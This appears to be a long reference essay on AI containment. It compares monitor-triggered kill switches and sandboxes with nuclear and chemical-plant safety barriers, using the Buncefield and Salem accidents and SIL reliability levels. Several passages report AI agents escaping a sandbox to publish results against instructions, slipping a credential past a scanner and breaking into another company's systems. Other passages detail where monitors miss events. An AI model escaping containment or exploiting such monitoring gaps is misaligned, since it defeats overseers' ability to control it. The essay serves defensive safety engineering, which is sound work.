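# Sandboxes and kill switches triggered by monitors: how AI containment depends on the danger signal

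## How monitors, sandboxes and kill switches work together

AI containment means limiting what an AI system can reach, change or continue doing when it behaves in ways its operators did not intend. It mainly concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, writing and running code, using other software and sending messages. Containment usually combines a sandbox, a monitor and a kill switch. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach or change. A monitor observes the agent's actions, text, internal activity or surroundings and reports signs of danger. A kill switch stops the agent or cuts off the computing power, network access or credentials it needs.

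A person or a program must operate a kill switch, often in response to a signal, called the trigger, from a monitor. If the monitor misses the danger or reports it after the harm is done, even a well-built switch won't prevent that harm. Containment therefore depends heavily on trigger assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the trigger will come when there is danger, and in time.

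### One agent through the trigger chain

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a small case that shows how these parts work together. OpenAI staff gave an internal model that could work alone for very long periods the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions ask entrants to submit to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have blocked the upload, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and published its result.

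The result was good, and the model had been given two conflicting instructions. Still, an agent had left its sandbox and broken a restriction, which is the sort of event monitored shutdowns are meant for. The trigger chain that should follow consists of detection, the decision to act, and the protective action. Here, a monitor reads the record of the agent's work during that hour and flags that the agent has turned from training methods to the limits of its sandbox. A person, or a program applying a rule, decides whether the flag justifies a stop. The kill switch then receives an order identifying what to stop, and cuts off the agent's computation or cancels its credentials. If all of this happens before the upload, the run ends in a safe state, where it can no longer cause the harm in question.

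In the actual incident, the upload succeeded. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and similar incidents, and as part of the fix it built a monitor that can pause an individual session in progress.

Staff can respond only to the events a monitor flags, and the kill switch works only if they order a stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitor flags 90% of dangerous events in time, staff order a stop for 90% of those, and the switch then works 99% of the time. Together they stop 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.99 of the dangerous events, or about 80%. A flawless switch would add less than one percentage point, while a flawless monitor would raise the total to about 89%.

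Containment can also fail between the alert and the shutdown. In September 2026 a monitor at OpenAI flagged an agent that had reached an outside service during training, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert about three minutes later. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert because of confusion over whether the monitoring system should have ended it automatically.

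### What a monitor can read

The most obvious thing for a monitor to check is the agent's tool actions: the commands it runs, the files it opens, and the requests it sends to other software. Many safety controls check these one at a time. That works badly for an agent that runs for hours. OpenAI found that every step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Coding agents ordinarily submit code to GitHub, and doing so in the speedrun was wrong only because of an instruction given much earlier. A monitor needed access to that instruction to detect the problem. OpenAI's replacement monitor therefore reads the whole trajectory, which is the full series of actions so far.

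A second source is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers or acts. It can reveal the model's purpose before any action does, but only to the extent that the model writes that purpose down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise describes a model whose reasoning states an intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one whose reasoning leaves this out.

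Monitors can also read activations, the numbers a model's network computes as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in those numbers that go with unwanted behaviour. Probes are attractive partly because they are inexpensive to run. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers, puts their extra cost near zero, since the model has to compute its activations anyway, whereas using a second model of similar ability as the monitor can double the cost of running the first.

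Network and identity logs come from the agent's surroundings, not from the agent, and record which machines contacted which others and which credentials opened which systems. A transcript may omit something that a network log contains, so comparing the two is a useful check. Cruder measurements also help. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes "circuit breakers" that halt an agent when it exceeds a limit on spending or request rate. Such limits involve no judgement about intent, and they would probably not have helped in the speedrun, where the harm was a single upload.

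### What a kill switch can cut

Kill switches differ mostly in how much they stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. TechTarget lists a gentle option, session quarantine, which suspends a troubled thread of work without crashing the agent. A hard stop ends the agent's network connections and running programs at once and revokes its keys.

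Operators can also stop a whole class of workloads. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. A kill switch could in principle also be built into the hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid authorisation. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

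Shutting down a whole cluster requires less specific information from the monitor than stopping a single agent, because operators only need to know that something in the cluster is at fault, not which agent. However, it also stops all the harmless work running there.

OpenAI's kill switch shows how engineers can make a narrow shutdown reliable. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service, announced in November 2026, that tracks and stops model workloads across the company's research infrastructure. Each research job gets an identifier when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the inference engine (the running model and the chips under it) checks with Control Room whether that identifier still has permission, and rejects the request if someone has ordered a stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the engine because it considered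 the researchers' code too scattered and too changeable to hold a critical protection. The switch can therefore stop a faulty experiment without relying on the experiment's code. If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests, as with a dead man's switch.

OpenAI says the longest delay between the stop order and the halt is 35 seconds, and attributes it to a cache of permissions that the engines need to handle the traffic. CIOL points out that this delay is measured from when the stop instruction reaches Control Room, so it excludes the time taken for a monitor to notice the problem and for a person or system to decide to act. OpenAI has released no independent test of the figure.

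### Sandboxes that block by default and sandboxes that tighten

In safety engineering, a barrier is a safeguard that can stop an accident sequence. A blast wall is a passive barrier because it works without detecting anything, while a sprinkler is an active barrier because heat has to set it off. Sandboxes can be passive or active, and a buyer or regulator cannot tell which kind they are getting from the word "sandbox" alone.

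A sandbox that blocks by default is passive, meaning it works whether or not anyone suspects the model. OpenAI, for example, now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. Sandboxes restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the host computer, and further perimeters cut the entire cluster off from the internet.

The alternative is to give an agent fairly wide access and restrict it when a warning comes, for instance by moving the agent into a restricted container and withdrawing its tools, an isolation technique TechTarget recommends to businesses. This keeps the agent more useful while nothing goes wrong. But the tighter sandbox takes effect only after the signal, so it can't contain harm that the monitor misses or detects too late.

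Some barriers that look passive depend on a monitor. A scanner that blocks outgoing messages containing a recognisable credential runs all the time and so seems to be part of the wall, but it protects only against what it recognises. That makes it an active barrier with a small monitor inside. OpenAI reported that the same long-running model got a credential past such a scanner.

Passive barriers, which need no trigger, can also fail, as when the model escaped the speedrun sandbox. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions, so the sandbox's good record was partly due to their lack of persistence. A sandbox alone also raises no alarm when a model escapes. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it now runs monitors alongside its sandboxes.

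### Automatic and human-confirmed shutdown

After a monitor raises a flag, a program or a person must decide whether to stop the AI. In an automatic shutdown a program decides, as when a circuit breaker trips at a spending limit, while in a human-confirmed shutdown a person looks at the evidence first.

The most important difference is probably whether the agent keeps working while a person checks the alarm. OpenAI's session monitor, built after the speedrun and similar incidents, pauses the work at once and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The monitoring system that the company set up for its research in August 2026 pages staff while the run continues, under a rule that they should pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A slow response leaves the agent idle under the first design, but gives a dangerous run more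 time to do damage under the second.

OpenAI's goal, as quoted by Axios, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and Control Room already accepts stop orders directly from the monitoring system. It is reasonable to hesitate before automating everything, since a false alarm on a long training run wastes far more than one in a single employee's session.

### Why "off" is not always safe

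The idea of a kill switch comes from the red button on a factory machine, which is usually harmless once stopped. AI systems often have no such safe state to stop in. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, defines an off-switch as a mechanism for effectively shutting down a system and gives two reasons why shutdown can be hard.

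Some tasks cannot be stopped safely just by switching off the software. If software is steering a car at speed, switching it off creates a danger, and another system built to reduce risk has to take over. The safe state is something like a car parked at the roadside, and reaching it takes working software. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through a financial transaction may leave records that contradict each other, which is why TechTarget pairs the stop with a rollback to an earlier known state.

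Rollback cannot undo a leak of information, so the upload has to be stopped before it happens. In the speedrun, OpenAI quickly closed the model's public submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced during an outside evaluation.

The other reason Song and colleagues give is that systems are distributed, so an agent does not run on a single machine. At OpenAI, a single research job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs at once, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Shutting down one server would therefore halt other people's work and leave part of the offending job running. Control Room avoids this by blocking an identifier wherever it appears. The underlying process may keep running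 after it loses permission, but it gets no more output from the model. A program that the agent has already started, such as one that copies files, can finish without further output. A full stop would also have to reach those programs and the agent's credentials.

Song and colleagues add that future systems might act to prevent their own shutdown, which they treat as a separate and harder research problem. The two difficulties above exist even when an agent does not resist shutdown.

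### A worked design: OpenAI's monitoring system of August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a complete trigger chain for a working laboratory. Activation classifiers run at every token the model produces and escalate possible concerns to automated investigators, which become more sophisticated and use more computing power at each step. The investigators examine tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who decide whether to pause the activity.

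Monitoring is done in stages to save money, because using a capable model to read everything closely would be very expensive. A cheap monitor screens everything, and more expensive ones check only what it selects. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run the model and produce output), though this varies widely between workloads. A monitor about as capable as the agent can double the cost if it reads everything. If it costs as much to run as the agent, a 20% overhead would pay for close reading of about one-fifth of the traffic.

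The weakness of any such arrangement is that the later stages never receive what the first stage lets through. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), a fuller account published in October, addresses this. The company tunes its probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms, and sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next stage anyway, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The sample will include only about one in twenty of the probes' misses, so it is more useful for estimating how often they miss than for catching individual cases.

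By October, the next stage was a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. After that, an investigating agent can reconstruct events and run code in isolation to examine evidence. For sensitive workloads, a last automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before it alerts a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI sends frontier training runs and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, directly to the reviewing model without screening them with probes first. This is more thorough, but the reviewer checks only at the end of each of the agent's turns and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. If the whole hour of the speedrun incident had fallen within one turn, a check at the end could have come after the upload. OpenAI says it is moving towards checking this traffic at least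 every 30 minutes, which would have put at least one check within that hour.

The extra computing that monitoring requires also affects which workloads a company monitors. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. It did not monitor every run that used tools. The August system covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of tools by the stronger Astra model. Monitoring a workload adds about 20% to the computing it needs for inference. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing this amounts to, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes, so outsiders cannot tell from the 20% figure how much of the company's work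 the monitor covers.

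## When several safeguards amount to a single barrier

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026 has classifiers, automated investigators, on-call staff and a way to stop the run, and the agent works inside a sandbox. Engineers at chemical plants and nuclear power stations have long had to judge how much protection such a list provides, and they would probably count fewer than five safeguards here. They count how many separate chances remain to stop an accident once something has gone wrong, rather than how many devices the plant has.

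### What earns credit as a barrier

Process-safety engineers count barriers separately for each accident scenario. They take a particular chain of events, such as a petrol tank overflowing because its level gauge has failed, and list everything that might interrupt it. An item on the list counts as an independent protection layer if it meets three conditions. It has to be effective, meaning it can stop the scenario by itself and in time. It has to be independent of whatever started the scenario and of every other layer the engineers count. It also has to be auditable, so that someone can check from test records and inspections whether it meets the first two conditions.

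The requirement that safeguards be independent usually removes the most items from the list. In the tank example, an alarm that reads the failed gauge does not count as a layer of protection, because the fault that started the overflow also kept the alarm from sounding. Two alarms on a second, working gauge count as one layer. An operator who acts only when an alarm sounds is part of that alarm's layer, not an additional one.

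If safeguards fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure rates. If one layer fails on one demand in 10 and an independent layer fails on one in 100, both fail together on about one demand in 1,000. This calculation is invalid for two layers that share a sensor, because if the sensor fails, both layers fail.

Nuclear regulators have a related rule, the single-failure criterion. It requires a safety system to work even when any one component fails, and it treats all the failures that follow from one fault as a single failure. The US Atomic Energy Commission formulated it in the mid-1960s and applied it first to the system that detects abnormal conditions and shuts the reactor down. Designers usually meet it by duplication, with two channels and two breakers, so that one of each is enough.

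A known weakness of duplication is that identical components can fail together because they work in the same conditions. *Item C-13*, an entry in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of generic safety concerns, covers this problem and also plants that use the same sensors for everyday control and for protection. The single-failure criterion cannot be used to predict how likely such failures are.

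Defence in depth is the broader policy of placing different kinds of safeguard one behind another. For reactors, the usual scheme has five levels: preventing faults, correcting deviations, controlling accidents, limiting severe accidents, and protecting people outside the site if radioactive material escapes. A shutdown system and a concrete containment building have very little in common, which is why having both is worth the money. But the phrase is easy to misuse, because a list of levels provides depth only if one level can fail without the next one failing too.

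### From sensor to actuator

A protective trip needs a sensor to measure something, logic to decide whether the measurement calls for action, and an actuator to carry it out. These correspond to detection, decision and protective action in an AI system's trigger chain.

NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, which analyzes two events at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, describes a reactor trip. Sensors measure conditions such as the water level in the steam generators. When the readings show unsafe conditions, relays signal two circuit breakers to open. The breakers sit in series on the line that powers the control-rod drives, so opening either one cuts the power and drops the rods into the core.

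An interlock at a fuel depot or chemical plant has the same parts. In the overfill switch at Buncefield, an English oil depot, the tank's floating lid rises with the petrol until it lifts a hanging weight. The weight moves a magnet, which operates an electrical switch, and the circuit closes the valves on the incoming pipelines.

Designers try to make parts fail in the safe direction. A coil in each Salem breaker opened the breaker when the coil lost voltage, so a cut wire would shut the reactor down. If OpenAI's Control Room service fails, the engines likewise reject all requests. This protects against lost power and lost connections, but not against a sensor that keeps reporting a normal reading in abnormal conditions, because a normal reading doesn't trigger the safeguard.

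When a trip is the only barrier left, an accident happens every time it fails on demand. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant needs its trip twice a year and the trip fails on one demand in 1,000. The plant can then expect an accident about every 500 years. An independent barrier behind the trip that fails one time in ten would extend this to about 5,000 years. Without that barrier, the trip would have to be ten times more reliable to give the same protection, and this requirement would apply to the sensor, logic and actuator combined.

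### Buncefield, 2005: both sensors failed

*Buncefield* (COMAH Competent Authority, 2011) is the official account of the accident's underlying causes, written by the two agencies that jointly regulate major hazards in England and Wales. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 3:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, so the reading on the control room screen stayed the same while the petrol kept rising. Three alarms, set at different heights, relied on this gauge, and none could sound because the frozen reading was below all of them. The supervisors relied on the alarms, so nothing prompted them to check the tank.

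The separate switch was higher up, with its own sensor and its own route to the pipeline valves. On paper it was the independent backup the gauge needed. Raising its test lever simulated a full tank, and lowering the lever disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever in the middle position between tests. The supplier had not told the contractor's staff what the padlock was for. They seem to have taken it for an anti-tamper device, and they did not fit it. After periodic tests they left the lever either in the disabling position or free to drop into it, so a switch could pass its test and then not work.

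Petrol began to spill from vents in the roof at 5:37. A cloud of vapour grew to about 360 metres across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, and the cloud exploded almost immediately. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, though nobody died, and the fire burned for five days. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that investigators secured convictions against five companies.

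On paper, Tank 912 had three alarms, a supervisor, a high-level switch, an emergency stop button and a bund, which is a wall around the tank to hold spilt fuel. The alarms and the supervisor all depended on one gauge, so they counted as one layer. The control room screens showed the stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that. The bund needed no signal, but it leaked, and it could only have held liquid, while the explosion came from vapour. That left two real layers against an overflow, the gauge and the switch, and neither was working.

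The weakness of each safeguard also made the depot more dependent on the other. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and the switch was frequently disabled. Management never examined the two problems together, although one supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. Auditors checked whether a safety system existed, but not whether it was any good or whether anyone followed it.

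A cross-check might have exposed the stuck gauge, since petrol was flowing into the tank while the gauge showed a constant level. The COMAH Competent Authority says later versions of the gauging system had an alarm for such mismatches. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says a similar function was already installed but apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912. In both accounts, the depot had no working check on its main sensor.

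The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that protection against overfilling should be independent of the instruments used for normal operation and should not rely on operators responding to alarms. A panel on the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion had already reached the same conclusion.

### Salem, 1983: the signal came and the breakers stayed shut

On 22 February 1983, Salem's first reactor was at 20% power during startup when the water level in its steam generators fell rapidly. The sensors and relays sent a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later, the operators shut the reactor down by hand in response to the falling water level.

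The investigation that followed focused on the cause of the manual trip and missed the failure of the automatic one, and the plant restarted. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers again failed to respond to a valid signal, and this time 25 seconds passed before the manual trip (*Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* gives about 30). Investigators realised that the breakers had also failed three days earlier only when they reviewed this second event.

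According to NRC's *Safety Evaluation Related to Plant Restart*, the plant's owner traced the failure to the undervoltage attachments, the devices that should have released the breakers when the voltage disappeared. Their latches had jammed, which NRC's *Issue 75* attributes to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The manual trip succeeded because it also energised a second device on each breaker, the shunt coil, which the automatic system did not use.

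The two breakers were of the same type and had the same worn part. Either could stop the reactor, so the pair looks like a standard way to meet the single-failure criterion, but the NRC analysis put the second breaker's chance of failing at 19% once the first had failed, compared with 0.15% for the first. Plants had already reported cases in which one breaker of such a pair failed to open.

With both breakers disabled, the next safeguard was the operators, who could trip the reactor by hand. The NRC analysis assumed that they would fail to do so one time in ten, and that other equipment might still prevent damage if they failed. It put the combined probability of core damage from the two events at 0.0046, or about 1 in 220.

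### The rule on diverse shutdown

The NRC set out the first fixes in a letter to all reactor operators in July 1983. According to NRC records, plants with Westinghouse reactors, including Salem, and plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors had to make the automatic signal energise the shunt coil as well. All plants had to test the different trip devices separately. Before restarting a reactor, operators also had to be able to establish why it had shut down and whether its safety equipment had worked. This last requirement addresses the mistake of 22 February, when a successful manual shutdown hid a broken trip for three days.

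In June 1984 the NRC followed with a broader rule, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. A scram is a rapid shutdown, and an anticipated transient is an upset expected during a plant's lifetime. William Dircks, the NRC's executive director for operations, gave loss of feedwater and loss of outside power as examples when he asked the commissioners to approve the change (Dircks, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*).

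The rule's requirements vary by reactor type. Reactors from Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox must have a second scram system of a different design, independent of the first. Boiling water reactors need an alternative way to insert the rods and a system that injects a boron solution to suppress the reaction. Westinghouse reactors did not have to add a second scram system but, like all pressurised water reactors, they need separate equipment that stops the turbine and starts the emergency feedwater if a scram fails.

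Salem was only one reason for the rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, a critical history by an advocacy group, traces the regulator's concern to the mid-1960s and describes a decade in which the regulator and a resistant industry exchanged studies and counter-studies. It calls the rule "too little, too late", arguing that other measures had already reduced the hazard.

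The NRC requires the backup to be independent only "from sensor output" onwards, so both systems may share the same sensors, a detail that matters for AI. That was a sensible answer to Salem, where the sensors had worked. It would not have helped at Buncefield, where a second set of valves triggered by the same stuck gauge would also have stayed open.

### The central argument

A monitored AI shutdown resembles Buncefield more than Salem, because its least certain part is usually the sensor. The argument of this reference can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

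1. The containment acts only on the monitor's signal.
2. It therefore cannot stop more than the monitor detects in time.
3. Nobody has established the monitor's reliability.

Conclusion: the monitor, the tightened sandbox and the kill switch earn credit as one barrier, at the monitor's level of assurance.

The first two premises determine how many barriers there are, and the third determines how effective the barrier is. Even if a developer proved that its monitor was excellent, the three devices would still be one good barrier rather than three.

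Treating safeguards that depend on the same monitor as independent makes the risk of failure look far lower than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor misses 10% of dangerous events, and that the sandbox tightening and the kill switch it triggers each fail 1% of the time. Multiplying these rates, as if the three were independent barriers, gives one failure in 100,000 dangerous events. But neither response activates when the monitor misses an event, so the actual rate is slightly above one in ten. Adding a third and a fourth response to the same signal would barely lower it.

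"In time" belongs in the second premise because an alarm that is correct but late stops nothing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) says a developer has lost control when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what its AI systems change within the time needed to prevent serious harm. The paper applies methods from aviation and other hazardous industries to an imaginary AI developer pieced together from public documents. It found that delay can make a valid stop order ineffective, and it lists the 30-minute monitoring delay among the points whose adequacy the public record does not settle.

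Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, reach a compatible result from industrial control. They compare two plants that hand control to an AI. One has a separate, already proven safety function that shuts the plant down whatever the AI does. Its engineers need only show that the AI and its monitor can't interfere with that function. If the monitor performs badly, the plant will shut down more often, but the extra shutdowns are inconvenient rather than dangerous.

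The other plant has no separate safety function. A monitor tracks the process and returns control to the old, trusted software when the process leaves its permitted range. The engineers have to prove that the monitor will detect the problem and hand over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old software can then avoid the danger, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the old software. A kill switch triggered by a monitor requires the same kind of proof. Showing that the switch works covers only what happens after it is triggered, so the engineers also need evidence that the monitor will trigger it in time.

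### A sandbox also blocks without the monitor

A sandbox that blocks by default, as in OpenAI's frontier training, is an exception to the first premise because it needs no signal from a monitor. Its default restrictions are a separate barrier and deserve separate credit, so the central argument applies only to what changes after an alarm. A developer who wants credit for "the sandbox" should therefore say which restrictions were in place before the alarm.

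Those restrictions have to meet the same three conditions as any other layer. The long-running OpenAI model that published its speedrun result found a weakness in its sandbox, so the barrier existed but was not effective in that scenario. The bunds at Buncefield failed similarly. They needed no trigger, and the depot's safety report claimed that they met industry codes, but their joints were neither watertight nor fire-resistant. Staff had seen leaks before the accident. Carlucci and colleagues assume that at least some agents run under restrictions, but not that these restrictions are comprehensive.

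### People notice things too

Salem is good evidence against the second premise. The automatic trip failed twice, and both times people shut the reactor down. The NRC acknowledged that the operators had identified the need for a shutdown themselves. If an engineer at an AI company can likewise see that a run has gone wrong and stop it, the containment can stop runs that the monitor misses.

Several things helped the Salem operators. They could see the water level for themselves, so they did not depend on the trip system to signal its own failure. They were at the controls and watching closely during a startup. Their manual trip used a coil that the automatic signal did not, but it opened the same two breakers. If the breakers themselves had seized, the manual trip would have failed too.

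A person who notices the danger late and has no safe way to intervene is hardly a barrier. At Buncefield, members of the public and waiting tanker drivers saw the vapour and told staff, but the tank was already overflowing. Their warning led someone to press the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

People count as a separate safeguard when they have their own information, enough time to act and a means of stopping the system that does not depend on the monitor. Staff who wait for the monitoring system to page them have none of these until the page arrives. A researcher who happens to read the logs of a run has the information, but nobody can audit a safeguard that depends on chance. Requiring human approval for unusual commands is a better candidate for a separate safeguard, because it works even when nobody suspects the agent.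 Carlucci and colleagues include it among the controls they assume, for commands that are not on an approved list. Its value depends on how carefully people read what they approve.

Salem also shows that a manual rescue can hide a fault. If an engineer stops a run by hand, someone should check whether the monitor had flagged it, because otherwise a broken monitor may go back into service with a good record.

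### There is some evidence about monitors

The third premise may seem too harsh, because developers do test their monitors. For instance, OpenAI samples a random 5% of unflagged traffic, which helps it estimate how often its probes miss.

An AI monitor should get some credit for such evidence, and the argument allows for this. "At the monitor's level of assurance" means as much credit as the evidence supports. The 5% sample supports a claim about how the probes perform compared with a more capable reviewer. It provides no evidence about events that both miss, which are the ones that reach the outside world with no alarm.

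Winther and Fredriksen raise a more general problem. Researchers showed over thirty years ago that testing alone cannot feasibly demonstrate the very high reliability that safety-critical software needs. Winther and Fredriksen therefore propose keeping AI out of the safety function and using something simple instead, such as a radar and a few fixed rules for avoiding collisions. AI monitoring instead relies on a classifier or language model as the safety function, so that model needs its own evidence of reliability. For an agent that writes code, there may be no simple rule that could replace the model. That is a reason to use AI monitors, but they should not be assumed to be more reliable than anyone has shown.

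A developer may hold better test results than it publishes, but outsiders deciding how much credit to give its safeguards can count only the evidence they can check. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but leave open whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes and whether excluded categories of code matter.

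Carlucci and colleagues also doubt the method of counting barriers. They set aside fault trees and similar techniques because these trace accidents to the failure of particular parts and assume a clear triggering event. Loss of control might instead come gradually, through ordinary shortcuts that make safeguards less independent. For example, they could not find out who writes the policies that the access controls, command lists and sandboxes enforce. If the same overworked team loosens all of these policies a little each month, three barriers may slowly become one without any part failing. This is a fair criticism of a count that is never updated, but it doesn't justify counting more safeguards as separate barriers.

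### Four AI arrangements

In a staged monitor like OpenAI's, each stage mainly examines what the previous one passed on, so the stages and the kill switch together form a single barrier. The network logs could have served as an independent sensor, but this design uses them only after an earlier stage has flagged something suspicious.

**Several responses to one monitor.** An alarm can pause the session, tighten the sandbox, revoke the agent's credentials and block its access to the model. These responses too amount to one barrier, because none of them is triggered if the monitor misses the event. Having several does help when one fails after an alarm. If the order to block the model fails, revoking the credentials may still prevent the harm, much as the shunt coil made up for the jammed latch at Salem.

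**A sandbox closed by default, with a monitored kill switch.** An agent works on machines with no route to the internet, and a monitor outside the sandbox can stop it. These are two barriers against an attack on an outside company, provided that the agent cannot reach the monitor and that breaking out of the sandbox does not also stop the monitor from observing the agent. Only the monitor protects against sabotage of code the agent is allowed to edit, because the sandbox permits those edits. A claim that an AI system has two barriers is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about much larger disasters: blocking one pathway lowers the risk from that pathway, but other pathways and shared weaknesses need to be examined separately.

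One monitor might read an agent's transcript while another reads network traffic, without using the first monitor's output. If each can stop the run through a separate mechanism, they can count as two barriers against harms that show up in both places, provided there is evidence that they don't fail on the same events. If the run stops only when both monitors flag a danger, they count as one barrier, and a weaker one than either monitor alone, because a miss by either lets the run continue. They also count as one barrier if both send their stop orders to a single kill switch, because a fault in the switch defeats them both.

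## How reliable a trigger must be and how that is shown

Counting barriers does not measure how reliable each one is. Safety engineers express a barrier's reliability as its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a protective function fails when the plant needs it. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 fails, on average, on one demand in 100.

The acceptable probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends on how often demands arise and how often the owner can accept an accident. Suppose an AI developer expects one event a year that calls for a shutdown, and could accept one uncontained event per century. Its containment then needs a PFD of at most 0.01, or 0.001 if it could accept only one such event per thousand years. A chemical plant can often estimate its demand rate from past operation, but an AI developer has to guess because next year's model may behave quite differently from this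 year's.

### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). These are the bands for functions that face no more than one demand a year:

| Level | Average PFD | Share of demands that the function handles |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 0.01 to just under 0.1 | more than 90%, up to 99% |
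| SIL 2 | from 0.001 to just under 0.01 | more than 99%, up to 99.9% |
| SIL 3 | from 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | more than 99.9%, up to 99.99% |
| SIL 4 | from 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | more than 99.99%, up to 99.999% |

A function that fails on one demand in ten, or more often, does not qualify for any safety integrity level (SIL). The figure covers the whole function from sensor to actuator, so a plant cannot claim SIL 2 just because its valve is reliable. For functions with more frequent demands, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

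### Hidden faults and proof tests

A trip that rarely operates can break months before anyone needs it, with no visible sign. Engineers therefore carry out proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal such hidden faults.

The effect of testing on the PFD is easy to derive for one channel, meaning a single path from sensor to actuator with no backup. Suppose that hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, and that engineers test the channel at intervals of T and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the channel works. After a time t, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in an almost straight line, from zero after one test to λT just before the next. A demand is equally likely at any moment in between, so the average is what matters, and the average height of a straight line that starts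 at zero is half its final height:

average PFD ≈ λT / 2

With 0.02 hidden dangerous failures a year and a yearly proof test, the average PFD is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. That is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Testing every six months would halve it to 0.005, well inside SIL 2, without changing the hardware.

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. If it finds only 90% of them, and the rest stay hidden until the owner replaces the channel after ten years, the average PFD becomes (0.9 × 0.02 × 1 / 2) + (0.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 2), or 0.019. That is nearly double the original figure, and more than half of it comes from the 10% of faults that the test misses. The formula also assumes that testing does no harm. At Buncefield, staff sometimes left the test lever in the position that disabled the high-level switch, so the PFD was 1 until somebody moved it back.

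Software safeguards can fail just as silently. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs classifiers meant to block help with making biological weapons. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers then failed to run on contractors' chats until April 2026. These classifiers filter misuse rather than monitor agents, but an agent monitor would fail in the same way if nobody connected it to part of the traffic. In a simple proof test, someone would write a harmless request that the classifier should block, send it through every route to the model, and check that it is blocked each time. Running this test weekly would have exposed the eleven-month gap within a week.

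According to its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic already does something like this for its network barriers. Where two machines should be unable to exchange traffic, an automatic test checks that they can't.

### Design faults

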